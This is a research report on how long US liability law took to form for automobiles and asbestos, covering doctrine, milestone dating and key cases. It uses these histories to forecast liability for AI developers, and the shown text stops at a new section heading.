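# How fast liability law formed for past technologies, and what that predicts for AI

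## How liability law forms and how its lag can be measured

Liability law decides who pays when a person or company injures someone. For familiar dangers, the answer is mostly predictable: a driver who runs a red light pays, usually through an insurer and without a trial. For a new technology, courts and legislatures need years to work out an answer. How long did they take for automobiles, asbestos, medical devices, data breaches and social media, and what do those delays suggest about when liability will change what AI developers do? Comparing these histories requires some basic law and a way of dating legal change that works equally well for cars in the 1910s and chatbots in the 2020s.

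Most of the law this report covers is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order payment to the injured person. In the United States, tort law belongs mostly to the states, and judges wrote its basic rules one case at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). This slows the law's development, because judges can rule only on disputes that somebody brings to them, and a ruling in Ohio does not bind a court in Texas. Tort law compensates victims, sometimes punishes wrongdoers, and is meant to deter harmful conduct. Deterrence matters most for a question about developers' conduct.

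### What an injured person must prove

Suppose a company sells a plug-in heater. One night a heater overheats in a rented bedroom, and the fire burns the tenant.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the tenant must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage of a kind courts compensate. The company might have breached its duty by skipping an overheating test that careful makers run. To prove causation, she must show that the fire would not have started if the company had run the test, and that fire is the kind of harm a heater maker could foresee from skipping it. Burns count as damage, but courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

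Juries usually decide breach and causation, but judges decide whether a duty exists, according to a National Academies Press survey of the law on driverless vehicles. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before a jury hears it.

The tenant would have trouble proving breach because the test records are in the company's files. Strict products liability removes that element by making a commercial seller liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The tenant has to show that the heater was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused her burns. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took every reasonable precaution. One common justification for this rule is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures.

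The case then depends on whether the heater was "defective". If a worker soldered this one thermostat badly, the heater has a manufacturing defect. If the box carries no instruction to keep the heater away from curtains, the heater may have a warning defect. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design, so every unit has it. An example is the lack of a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over.

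Strict liability is less strict for design defects than its name suggests. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Most now use some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the benefits of the design against its dangers. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes this test as "negligence-inflected". The tenant and the company would argue about what a tip-over switch costs, how many fires it would prevent and whether the heater would still work well with it, which is close to arguing about whether a careful company would have fitted one. With software, courts must first decide whether it is a product at all, a question heaters never raise. Strict products liability applies to products, and courts have traditionally treated services and many intangible things differently, which leaves room for long disputes.

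Two other doctrines, standing and preemption, can block a claim regardless of its merits. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. The burned tenant has standing, but a neighbor who owns the same heater and only fears a fire may not. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, which can bar some or all state injury claims. In 1998, for example, Congress gave broad immunity to companies that supply raw materials for medical implants. Congress can also move claims to a different forum. A 1986 statute sends claims for childhood vaccine injuries to a special federal forum, where awards for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000.

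### From a first suit to routine settlement

When the tenant sues, the company will probably file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law gives her no remedy even if everything she alleges is true. If the judge denies the motion, the tenant has not won the case, but she gains the right to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Many cases settle at this point. A few go to trial, and the loser may appeal. An appeals court's published opinion binds the courts below it, while courts in other states may follow or ignore it.

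*The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) traces how strict products liability became law. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court proposed the rule in an opinion that no colleague joined. Nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, he wrote the unanimous opinion that adopted it. In 1964 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, put the rule into its Restatement of Torts, an influential but nonbinding summary of the law. Fourteen states had adopted the rule within three years, and about three times as many had after roughly a decade, so most of the delay came before the first court adopted it.

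The Restatement went beyond existing case law. Its drafter, William Prosser, cited forty cases as proof that courts were already turning to strict liability. Two decades later the legal historian George Priest read them and found that three clearly supported the claim and five possibly did. In the other thirty-two, courts had only loosened older rules of contract and negligence. Sharkey (2023), reviewing a history of tort law by Abraham and White, discusses what the two historians call "cloaking," in which judges present a change in the law as something the precedents already required. Anyone dating a legal change therefore has to check what courts did, because the courts' own account of when a rule became established may be years off.

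Adoption by other states follows patterns too. Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, tracked 23 new doctrines through the state courts over a century. *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2012) examined strict liability for manufacturing defects from 1963 to 1987. Courts appeared to follow other states in the same federal judicial region, and such connections mattered more than economic or political conditions. Differences between states often fade with time. Abraham (2009) observes that state laws can look starkly different at one time and yet converge over several decades.

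A legislature can shorten this process by passing a statute. Model principles might also shorten it. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* suggests that the American Law Institute or a similar body write them for AI, to make state law more uniform and predictable. Either way, in the last stage, lawyers on both sides can estimate what a claim is worth, and they routinely settle it. Car accident law has reached the point where high-volume firms, known as "settlement mills", process modest claims almost as paperwork.

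### Suits on behalf of many people

One tenant's claim is a small expense for a large manufacturer, but the total becomes serious when many people sue. American courts can combine their claims in several ways.

In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and the result generally binds all class members who do not opt out. Class actions work best when the losses are similar, such as the price each buyer paid for a faulty heater. If the heaters cause fires, the burns and the circumstances differ from person to person, so a judge may well refuse to treat the injury claims as one case.

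Injury claims more often end up in multidistrict litigation (MDL), which groups many similar federal lawsuits before one judge for pretrial work. A 1968 statute lets a panel of seven federal judges transfer cases that share questions of fact. Each plaintiff keeps an individual lawsuit, which can in theory return to its original court for trial. The policy wiki PolicyRisk notes that most settle first, which gives the one judge great influence over thousands of claims. The largest MDL in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026), over talcum powder, had 68,914 pending actions on August 3, 2026. A large number of complaints does not guarantee an MDL. The panel granted 21 of the 32 requests it considered in 2025, and Mondaq's *Product Liability Litigation and the 2025 Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation* reports that the panel hesitated where the range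 of defendants and claims was too open-ended.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can also sue. They usually rely on consumer protection statutes and ask for penalties and court orders that change a company's practices. Because they sue in the name of the state, they do not have to recruit injured clients or persuade a judge to certify a class, and they can act while private injury law is still unsettled.

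### Six milestones

Six dated events make it possible to compare technologies a century apart. The lag to a milestone is the number of years from wide deployment to that milestone.

| Milestone | What happens | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | Ordinary people begin to meet the technology routinely | Sales, registration or usage figures; the date of invention does not count |
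| First suit | Somebody sues over an injury from the technology | A court docket or, for older technologies, the earliest published decision |
| First lasting ruling for plaintiffs | A court holds that this kind of defendant can be liable | No higher court reverses the ruling, and later courts rely on it; a verdict or settlement alone does not count |
| Mass claims | Many injured people sue together or in parallel | An MDL, a class action or a comparable wave of suits, including suits by several states |
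| Settled rule | The parties can predict most outcomes and usually settle without contesting the rule | Agreement among most states or a stable statute, together with routine settlement |
| Design response | A company changes a product or practice because of liability | Settlement terms, court orders, company documents or testimony that tie the change to liability |

Early court records are patchy, so the first published decision gives only the latest possible date for the first suit. Annual counts of claims can also mislead. CPR's *MDL Cases Soar* reports that in the multidistrict litigation (MDL) over allegedly defective earplugs, the largest in history, new filings in one Florida federal district fell from 23,624 in fiscal 2024 to 15 in fiscal 2025. That drop reflects the course of the litigation, not a change in the number of people with damaged hearing. The date when mass claims begin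 is therefore more useful than their number in any one year.

Design response is the hardest milestone to establish, because timing alone does not show why a company changed its product. If the heater company adds a tip-over switch a year after the tenant's suit, it may be reacting to the suit, to a new safety regulation, or to a retailer that refuses to stock the old model.

The milestones can arrive out of order, and some may never arrive. A company may redesign a product after one frightening verdict, long before the rule settles. When a milestone is still missing, we can record only a minimum lag. If a technology spread ten years ago and no settled rule exists, the lag is more than ten years.

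### Why one history yields several lags

An earlier attempt to measure legal delay shows how much the result depends on the choice of dates. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, an online collection about regulation rather than liability, puts the lag for computer hacking at about 30 years. Its chronology also supports shorter lags, each valid for its choice of start and end dates. In the mid-1960s, hobbyists found out how to manipulate the telephone network to make free calls, and Congress passed computer crime laws about 20 years later, in the mid-1980s. The lag is about 15 years if it starts in 1971, when the future founders of Apple were selling devices for making free calls. If it ends with the federal crackdown around 1990 instead, it is about 19 years from 1971 or 25 from the mid-1960s.

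Liability has the same problem, mostly because the end date is hard to fix. The textbook example is *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, the 1916 decision in which New York's highest court let an injured driver sue a carmaker for negligence without having a contract with it. The old contract requirement, called privity, took much longer to disappear. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) shows that New York's own intermediate appeals courts alternately helped and hindered the new rule for the next thirty years. Mississippi's supreme court rejected the rule in 1928. A federal appeals court predicted with some confidence in 1957 that Mississippi would adopt it, but the state's judges declined to do so in 1962. Mississippi adopted the rule in 1966, the last state to do so, fifty years after the New York ruling.

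Scholars dispute both when the lag began and when most states had adopted *MacPherson*. Prosser thought it soon became the majority rule, but Drake (2011) notes that scholars disagree about how broadly and quickly courts in other states adopted it. Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, argues that American courts held manufacturers liable for negligence throughout the nineteenth century and routinely ignored or rejected the privity defense. If that is right, *MacPherson* mostly confirmed existing practice, and much of the supposed delay never happened.

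The lag also depends on who the defendant is. The burned tenant could sue her landlord under existing law for installing the heater badly, but a claim against the manufacturer might need new law. For driverless vehicles, the National Academies Press survey predicted that suits over users' negligence would predominate at first, that claims against manufacturers would later replace some of them, and that it would take longer still for many plaintiffs to challenge the driverless functions themselves. With AI, the corresponding defendants are the deployer, who uses a model in a product or service, and the developer, who builds the model. A short lag for deployers would be weak evidence of a short lag for developers.

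Legislatures can also change a settled rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) reports that from the 1960s on, strict liability made it much easier for injured people to recover damages, and that from the 1980s on, many states passed laws limiting recovery. In the 1960s and 1970s, many states moved small car accident claims out of the courts and into no-fault insurance, and a few later repealed those laws. "Settled" can therefore only mean that a rule has been stable long enough for people to plan around it. This makes a figure for the lag hard to interpret without a stated start, end and type of defendant.

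### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes are used to forecast a new one. For example, if seven of ten earlier technologies had reached some milestone within twenty years, the first estimate for the next technology would be 70%, which the forecaster would then adjust for what is special about it. The method assumes that the cases are similar enough to compare. Gifford (2018) gives some support for that in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, where he argues that waves of technological change explain the most important transformations of American tort law, from steam locomotives onward. Still, five histories are a small class, and they are not a random sample. Asbestos and social media are well known because they produced enormous litigation, whereas a technology that hurt people but never led to a successful suit leaves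 few records. A class built from famous cases will therefore tend to overstate how reliably liability arrives.

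## Automobiles, from the first reported suit to liability for car design

Liability law developed much faster for drivers than for carmakers. A convenient starting date for both is 1896, when the Duryea Motor Wagon Company of Massachusetts became the first American company to sell multiple cars built to one design, thirteen in all. Courts held careless drivers liable within a few years, though decades passed before most drivers could pay damages. Until the late 1960s, carmakers mostly escaped liability for designs that made crashes deadlier.

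### Drivers and the frightened horse

On October 18, 1898, a laundry's delivery horse stood tied to a thirty-pound weight in Tracy Park, a narrow street in Rochester, New York. Jonathan West came along in a steam carriage he had built, with a smokestack at the back, and the horse bolted, damaging the wagon and harness. The laundry's owners sued in February 1899, and the city court awarded them $17.45 for the damage and $25 because the fright had made the horse more nervous and so less valuable.

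West appealed and won. The New York County Court's decision in *Nason v. West* (1900) is the first published tort decision about a car. The judge wrote that horses had no superior right to the road, so the owners could recover only if West had driven carelessly, and he had slowed down as he approached. The judge also reasoned that the lasting public benefit of new vehicles outweighed their temporary dangers, and doubted that anyone could measure the scare's lasting psychological effect on the horse.

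Eleven months later, the Appellate Division restored the award in *Mason v. West* (1901), the same case with the name spelled differently. The judges pointed to testimony that people could hear the carriage two blocks away and that West had kept up ten or twelve miles an hour until the horse was frightened. The county court had no power to reweigh that evidence. The two courts disagreed about the evidence, but both applied ordinary negligence, and neither thought a car needed new law. By 1907, courts in Indiana and Washington had cited the 1901 decision.

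Some plaintiffs' lawyers did want new law. *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation* (1936), which Richard Nixon wrote as a law student, describes how they urged courts to treat drivers like the keepers of vicious dogs, who are liable for a bite however careful they have been. Courts refused from the beginning, then spent decades deciding what careful driving meant. In 1909 a Wisconsin court held that a driver at night must be able to stop within the range of his headlights. In 1927 the US Supreme Court suggested that a driver who could not see whether a train was coming should get out of the car and look, but in 1934 it declined to apply that rule. By 1936, Nixon observed, courts were leaving more of these questions to juries, and a survey of four cities had found that juries sided with plaintiffs about two-thirds of the time.

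### Drivers who could not pay

A victim could not collect a judgment from a driver who had no money or insurance. Travelers wrote the first motor policy in 1898, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 45 companies sold such cover by the First World War, but most car owners did not buy it. Gifford reports that the rate of car deaths rose by 500 percent between 1913 and 1931, and that 33,000 people died in car accidents in 1930.

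Between 1928 and 1932, a committee of lawyers and judges working for Columbia University studied how much compensation car accident victims received. Shippen Lewis reported the results in *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan* (1936). When the driver had insurance, 96% of permanently disabled victims received some compensation, against 21% when the driver had none. For deaths the figures were 88% and 17%. In 165 fatal cases, insurers paid an average of $1,400, while medical and funeral bills averaged $570. In another 129 fatal cases, uninsured drivers paid an average of $80 toward bills averaging $600. Insurers estimated that only 27.3% of American motor vehicles had liability cover in 1929. Lewis, who directed the study and wanted reform, acknowledged that the cases came from ten localities and were a tiny share of all accidents, but these limits are unlikely to explain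 so wide a gap.

Massachusetts was the first state to require car insurance, and the law took effect eight years after the state began studying the idea. Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* (1936) begins the history in 1919, when the legislature asked two state officials to study compulsory insurance. They recommended it. The members of a second inquiry preferred to give the victim a claim on the car itself, partly because they feared that compulsory insurance would lead to more injuries. A third inquiry recommended insurance again, and the legislature passed the law in 1925, effective January 1, 1927. Before registering a car, an owner had to show cover of $5,000 per injured person and $10,000 per accident. If the driver had broken the terms of the policy, the insurer still had to pay the victim's judgment before trying to recover the money from the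 driver.

Most other states chose milder financial responsibility laws, which let an owner either buy insurance or prove that he could pay a claim. By 1935, 29 jurisdictions had one. The big insurance companies opposed compulsory insurance even though it would have brought them customers. Lewis thought they feared that a state that required insurance would soon start selling it.

Once insurance was universal, changes in the liability rule immediately affected premiums. In 1935 the highest court of Massachusetts held drivers liable for injuries that resulted from breaking certain traffic rules, even if the drivers had not been negligent. Insurers added $6.50 a year to the premium for a private car. The legislature abolished the new liability in February 1936.

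It is less clear that any of this made people drive better. Lewis argued that drivers take care because they fear a collision or the criminal law, and that they hardly think about damages. He knew of no reliable statistics on how any compensation law had affected the number of accidents.

### No-fault plans and settlement by formula

The Columbia committee wanted to go beyond compulsory insurance. Its 1932 proposal, the Columbia Plan, copied workers' compensation, in which an injured worker receives limited benefits without proving that the employer was careless. Lewis argued mainly that many accidents come from a moment's inattention that nobody can always avoid, so looking for the guilty party settles very little. The committee estimated that premiums in Massachusetts would rise by up to 61% if benefits matched New York's generous workers' compensation scale. Four years later, no state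 had given up the negligence rule for car accidents.

In 1965, the law professors Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell revived the idea with a compromise plan. A driver's own insurer would pay medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, regardless of who caused the accident, and only seriously injured people could sue for pain and suffering. Massachusetts adopted the first such law in 1970. By 1976, more than two dozen states had some form of no-fault, and no others have adopted it since. The promised savings did not appear. Gifford cites a RAND analysis that attributes this to medical costs, which were higher in no-fault states than elsewhere.

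The no-fault campaign still changed negligence law. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly careless could recover nothing. In a 2018 Jotwell review of Nora Freeman Engstrom's *When Cars Crash*, John Goldberg writes that car insurers stopped resisting comparative fault, which only reduces the award, because they hoped to weaken the no-fault movement.

By then insurers had built something close to a no-fault system without any statute. H. Laurence Ross's *Settled Out of Court* (1970) found that claims adjusters decided who was at fault mainly by asking who had broken a traffic law, and that they sorted accidents into a few types, such as rear-end collisions and red-light cases. In Gifford's summary of the findings, a claimant with provable losses usually recovered something even when the legal case was weak, and almost always got at least the medical bills.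 Adjusters often set the total at three times those bills.

Settlement of this kind was decades older than Ross's study. By about 1930, car claims against insured drivers were already close to routine. The Columbia investigators had examined 1,749 accidents involving insured drivers in Boston and Worcester, and the insurers had paid something in all but 139 of them.

### Carmakers and the end of privity

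People hurt by defective cars faced a different obstacle, the privity rule. In the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and injured its driver, who sued the contractor responsible for maintaining it. The court held that the contractor owed the driver nothing because his contract was with the Postmaster General. On its face, the rule protected nearly every carmaker, because carmakers sold to dealers, who sold to the public.

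American courts began making exceptions to the rule long before cars existed. Sally Clarke's *Unmanageable Risks* (2005) describes the first, the New York case *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). A supplier had labeled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract and sold it to a druggist. The mistake endangered the final customer rather than the druggist, and the court let her recover from the supplier. Later New York decisions extended the exception to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn.

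In May 1910 Donald MacPherson, a stonecutter, bought a Buick runabout from a dealer in Schenectady. One of its wooden wheels later collapsed, throwing him from the car and injuring him. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the weak wood and that Buick had made no such inspection. The case went through two rounds in the lower courts before New York's highest court decided it in March 1916.

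Judge Benjamin Cardozo concluded from the poison cases that the exception had always covered anything "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made", not only poison. He added that the maker must know that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. If both conditions are met, the maker owes those people a duty of care, whether or not they have a contract with it.

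This applied easily to the Buick. The car could reach fifty miles an hour and seated three people, so a weak wheel obviously endangered them. The direct buyer was a dealer, about the only person who could be counted on not to use the car, and the privity rule would have protected only him. Buick could not shift the blame to the wheel company, because Buick sold the finished car and could have tested the parts. Cardozo remarked that precedents from the stagecoach era did not suit modern travel.

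*MacPherson* gave injured people a negligence claim, but they still had to prove carelessness. That could be difficult even when a wooden wheel broke. Clarke cites a 1933 government study that found fungus could weaken wood before an inspector could readily see decay.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

In the New Jersey case *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), negligence was too hard to prove. Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth, and ten days after delivery his wife Helen was driving it at about twenty miles an hour when she heard a crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car ran into a wall. The crash destroyed the front of the car, and no one could tell what had failed, so the trial judge dismissed the negligence claims.

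The Henningsens won on warranty, a branch of contract law. Sellers of goods implicitly promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use, and the New Jersey Supreme Court held that Chrysler's promise covered the buyer's wife, although she had not bought the car herself. The sales form limited Chrysler's obligation to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, but the court refused to enforce that limit. All the major American carmakers used the same form, so a buyer could not get better terms from another of them.

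This was already liability without fault, though it still rested on contract. California moved the rule into tort law with *Greenman* in 1963, and the American Law Institute published its version in 1965 as section 402A of the Restatement. Section 402A also covered injured people who had not bought the product from the defendant. Virtually every state had adopted strict liability or an equivalent by the mid-1980s, according to Gifford. The early cases mostly concerned manufacturing defects, such as a cracked steering part, and left liability for design largely unsettled.

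### Whether a car must protect people in a crash

Bad driving causes most deaths in cars. Carmakers argued that they were responsible only for defects that caused accidents and had no duty to make accidents survivable.

In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a car struck the side of a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon, which collapsed and killed the driver. His family argued that General Motors should have fitted side rails to the frame, as some competitors did. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for General Motors, with one judge dissenting. It accepted that the company could foresee collisions, but held that colliding was not part of a car's intended purpose.

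Two years later the federal appeals court in St. Louis reached the opposite result in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The steering column of a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair ran in one rigid piece almost to the front of the car, and in a head-on crash it drove the steering wheel back into the driver's head. The judges reasoned that people buy cars to travel on roads where some of them are certain to have collisions, so traveling safely was part of the intended use. A maker had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable dangers in a crash. The company would pay only for the harm beyond what the driver would have suffered in a reasonably designed car.

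That last point answered the complaint that *Larsen* would make carmakers insure everybody against bad driving. It also made these cases expensive, since experts had to estimate how badly the same person would have been hurt in a hypothetical car with a safer design. Other courts nevertheless followed *Larsen*, and in *Huff v. White Motor* (1977) the Chicago court overruled its decision in *Evans*.

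Courts still needed a way to judge a design. Asking what an ordinary consumer would expect worked badly for complicated machines. In *Heaton v. Ford* (1967), Gifford's example, a truck had hit a rock five or six inches across, and the Oregon court thought jurors could only guess how much damage an ordinary buyer would expect such a rock to do. From the mid-1970s courts turned to the risk-utility test. The Cato Institute describes carmaker liability today as primarily negligence-based.

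### Credit for safer cars

The court decided *Larsen* just as the federal government began to regulate car design. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required minimum safety standards for all new cars, and the first took effect in January 1968. Congress left injury suits in place, so meeting a federal standard did not exempt a carmaker from liability under state common law.

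By federal figures, the death rate fell afterward from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 2.6 in 1983. Safer cars, better roads and the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour that Congress imposed in 1974 probably all helped. But the rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921, so most of the decline came before the act and before any court required a crashworthy design.

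General Motors fitted steering columns that collapse on impact to its 1967 models. A federal standard required such columns from January 1968, and the *Larsen* decision came that March, so the ruling cannot have caused the change. The prospect of liability may have contributed, since more than a hundred suits over the Corvair were pending by the mid-1960s, but so may the prospect of regulation and the bad publicity. There is also reason to expect standards to have more effect than early rulings, because a standard binds every carmaker from a fixed date, whereas *Larsen* allowed a jury to judge one company's steering column and other courts were free to ignore the decision.

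The act probably did more than liability to bring about the design changes of the late 1960s, but how much more is a guess, because the same companies faced both pressures at once. The two pressures are also hard to separate in the case of the Ford Pinto a decade later. Ford recalled the car in June 1978 over fires in rear-end crashes, four months after a very large jury verdict and one month after the federal regulator found a safety defect.

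The case for liability is much stronger in a suit against General Motors. Brooke Melton died in 2010 in a Chevrolet Cobalt whose ignition could switch off when a heavy key chain pulled on the key, disabling the power steering, brakes and airbags. The regulator had data showing that Cobalt airbags were failing to deploy, but it did not act. According to Jotwell's review, her parents' lawsuit uncovered the defect, and General Motors then dismissed employees, reorganized its engineering division and set up a scheme to compensate victims.

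Carmakers responded to liability in some ways that did not make cars safer. Clarke argues that early carmakers sold through franchised dealers partly because of liability for defects, a reason business historians had overlooked.

### The lags from 1896

The lags for drivers and carmakers are as follows. The later dates are approximate, because mass claims and settled rules built up over years.

| Milestone | Drivers | Lag in years | Carmakers | Lag in years |
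|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suit | 1899 | 3 | 1912 at the latest | 16 at most |
| First lasting ruling for plaintiffs | 1901, *Mason* | 5 | 1916, *MacPherson*, for careless manufacture; 1968, *Larsen*, for design in a crash | 20; 72 |
| Mass claims | 1920s | about 30 | Mid-1960s, Corvair suits | about 70 |
| Settled rule | About 1935, with financial responsibility laws in most states | about 39 | Mid-1980s, with strict liability nearly everywhere | about 90 |
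| Design response | No clear example | – | 1978, Pinto recall, shared with regulation | 82 |

Counting from 1896 makes these lags look long, because hardly anyone owned a car then. Pearl (2020), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, notes that motor vehicles outnumbered horse-drawn carriages in New York by 1912, which is a better date for wide deployment, at least in cities. *MacPherson* came four years after 1912 and *Larsen* 56 years after, while the first ruling against a driver came eleven years before. Whichever starting date is used, carmakers became liable for careless manufacture 15 years after drivers became liable for careless driving, and for how a car's design performed in a crash 67 years after.

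## Asbestos, from industrial use to mass claims and bankruptcy

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, insulates well and costs little to mine. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that ranges from mild to fatal. It can also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year or two. Companies sold asbestos for about ninety years before an American appeals court held manufacturers liable to a worker who had installed their products. Nine years later, the largest American producer filed for bankruptcy.

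### Warnings before the lawsuits

Asbestos mining began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from the mineral, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. Cheap fireproof building panels and car brakes then raised demand. Virta (2006), in *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003*, estimates that by 1910 the United States was using 43% of world production, more than any other country.

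The first official warning came in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said that all nine people he had first worked beside were dead. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were by then controlling the dust better. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. But by 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

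Two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, published the first health survey of asbestos workers in 1930. They examined 363 people and found asbestosis in about a quarter. Nobody with less than four years in the job had it, but 66% of those with twenty years or more did. These figures were probably too low, because the inspectors examined only current employees and missed anyone who had left because of illness. Britain introduced dust controls, medical checks and compensation in 1931, but only for parts of the manufacturing process. Officials brought two prosecutions under the rules in 37 years.

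American claims began at about the same time. The first official workers' compensation claim over asbestos dates from 1927, according to Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). In 1929 employees of Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, sued the company. It later settled, which left no ruling for later plaintiffs to rely on.

In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, published findings about the people who installed asbestos. Companies had refused him access to their records, so he used trade union records. Of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times the normal rate.

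### Tomplait and Borel

*Confirmation of Asbestos Hazards Sparks Widespread Litigation* (Bartocci, 2023) describes the case of Tomplait, a Texas insulator who claimed compensation in December 1961. The state's accident board refused the claim. Tomplait's lawyer, Ward Stephenson, challenged the refusal in court, and three insurance companies eventually settled for $7,500 in total. In December 1966, Stephenson sued eleven companies, including asbestos manufacturers, for $500,000. Five companies settled for $15,000 each. Fibreboard Paper Products went to trial, and the jury found it not liable.

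Stephenson's next client was Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation since 1936. Borel testified that he used to blow the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but the insulators told one another that it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in January 1969, and he sued eleven manufacturers that October. He died before the trial, and his widow took his place as plaintiff.

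The jury found most of the remaining manufacturers negligent, but it also found Borel careless about his own safety, so contributory negligence defeated the negligence claim. However, the jury found all six manufacturers strictly liable and put the damages at $79,436.24. The Texas Supreme Court had adopted strict products liability only in 1967, after Tomplait sued and two years before Borel did.

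The federal appeals court for Texas upheld the verdict in September 1973. The manufacturers had argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators before about 1968. Judge Wisdom agreed that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it can reasonably foresee, which makes strict liability for failing to warn much like negligence. But he held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. They had to keep up with the science and were presumed to know its findings. They also had to test their own products in proportion to the danger.

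By that standard, the manufacturers' case was weak. Their own expert witness testified that in the 1930s it was common knowledge that asbestos dust caused asbestosis. The evidence indicated that none of the manufacturers had tested how their products affected insulators, or checked whether insulators breathed in more dust than the limits an association of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947.

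The manufacturers also argued that the product's usefulness outweighed its danger. Wisdom answered that this might justify selling asbestos, but not selling it without a warning, because a worker has the right to decide whether to take the risk. The manufacturers had to give the warning in a way reasonably likely to reach the insulators themselves, rather than leave it to the contractors who employed them.

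Causation was harder to prove because Borel had breathed dust from many companies' products over 33 years, and no doctor could tell which fibers had made him ill. The court reasoned that each exposure adds to the damage, so the jury could find that every manufacturer had caused some of it. Under joint and several liability, each manufacturer was liable for the whole amount unless the manufacturers could show a reasonable way to divide the harm.

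White, in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*, writes that courts came to require only evidence that a defendant's product had been present at the plaintiff's workplace. Without some such rule, most later asbestos suits would probably have failed. Courts did not relax the standard of proof in this way for people poisoned by lead paint, who generally lost because their homes had many layers of paint and they could not prove which manufacturer's had harmed them.

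### Latency, workers' compensation and concealment

Asbestos diseases develop slowly. Mesothelioma typically appears 20 to 40 years after the first exposure but can take as long as 71 (Mazurek, Syamlal and colleagues, *Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality*, 2017). Someone who first handled asbestos in a shipyard in 1942 might have had no illness to sue over until the 1970s.

The delay also misled researchers, who found only three cases of asbestosis in a 1945 survey of insulation workers in US Navy shipyards and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short for the disease to show. The manufacturers relied on this survey in their defense against Borel.

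Time limits also made it harder for workers to sue. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) explains that many state courts at first started the one- or two-year limit at the worker's first exposure, so a claim could expire decades before the worker became ill. Many legislatures later changed the law to start the limit when the victim knew, or should have known, of the injury.

Factory workers could not sue the asbestos producers that had employed them and exposed them to the dust, because workers' compensation was their only legal remedy against their employer, even if the program rejected their claim. White describes how the producers supported these programs while lobbying for low benefits and strict eligibility rules. Many employees left their jobs without knowing they were ill, and others missed short deadlines. In 1969 Johns-Manville paid nearly $1 million to 285 employees with severe asbestosis,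 about $3,500 each. Insulators could sue the manufacturers because they were not their employees, but before the 1960s they had to prove negligence.

Companies also hid what they knew. In 1929 Johns-Manville and several other producers commissioned medical research on asbestos and lung disease. The results, which reached Johns-Manville in 1931, strongly indicated a severe hazard, and the company tried to suppress them. White adds that Johns-Manville examined its own workers and did not tell those with asbestosis that they had it, to hold down compensation claims.

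Keeping a diagnosis from a worker clearly delays a suit, but the hidden research probably did less to delay the first ruling, because so much about asbestosis was already public. An expert told the *Borel* jury that "dozens and dozens" of articles had appeared before 1935, and Judge Wisdom relied mainly on published studies to show that the danger was foreseeable.

Legal barriers, rather than latency, probably explain most of the wait between 1930 and 1973. Many long-serving workers were already ill in 1930, and doctors had reported asbestosis among American insulators by 1934. These people mostly had no defendant they could sue under a rule that gave them a realistic chance of winning. Plaintiffs won a lasting ruling just six years after Texas adopted such a rule. Latency better explains why claims then kept growing for decades, since about half of the asbestos Americans used between 1900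 and 2003 went into products after 1960.

### From one ruling to mass claims

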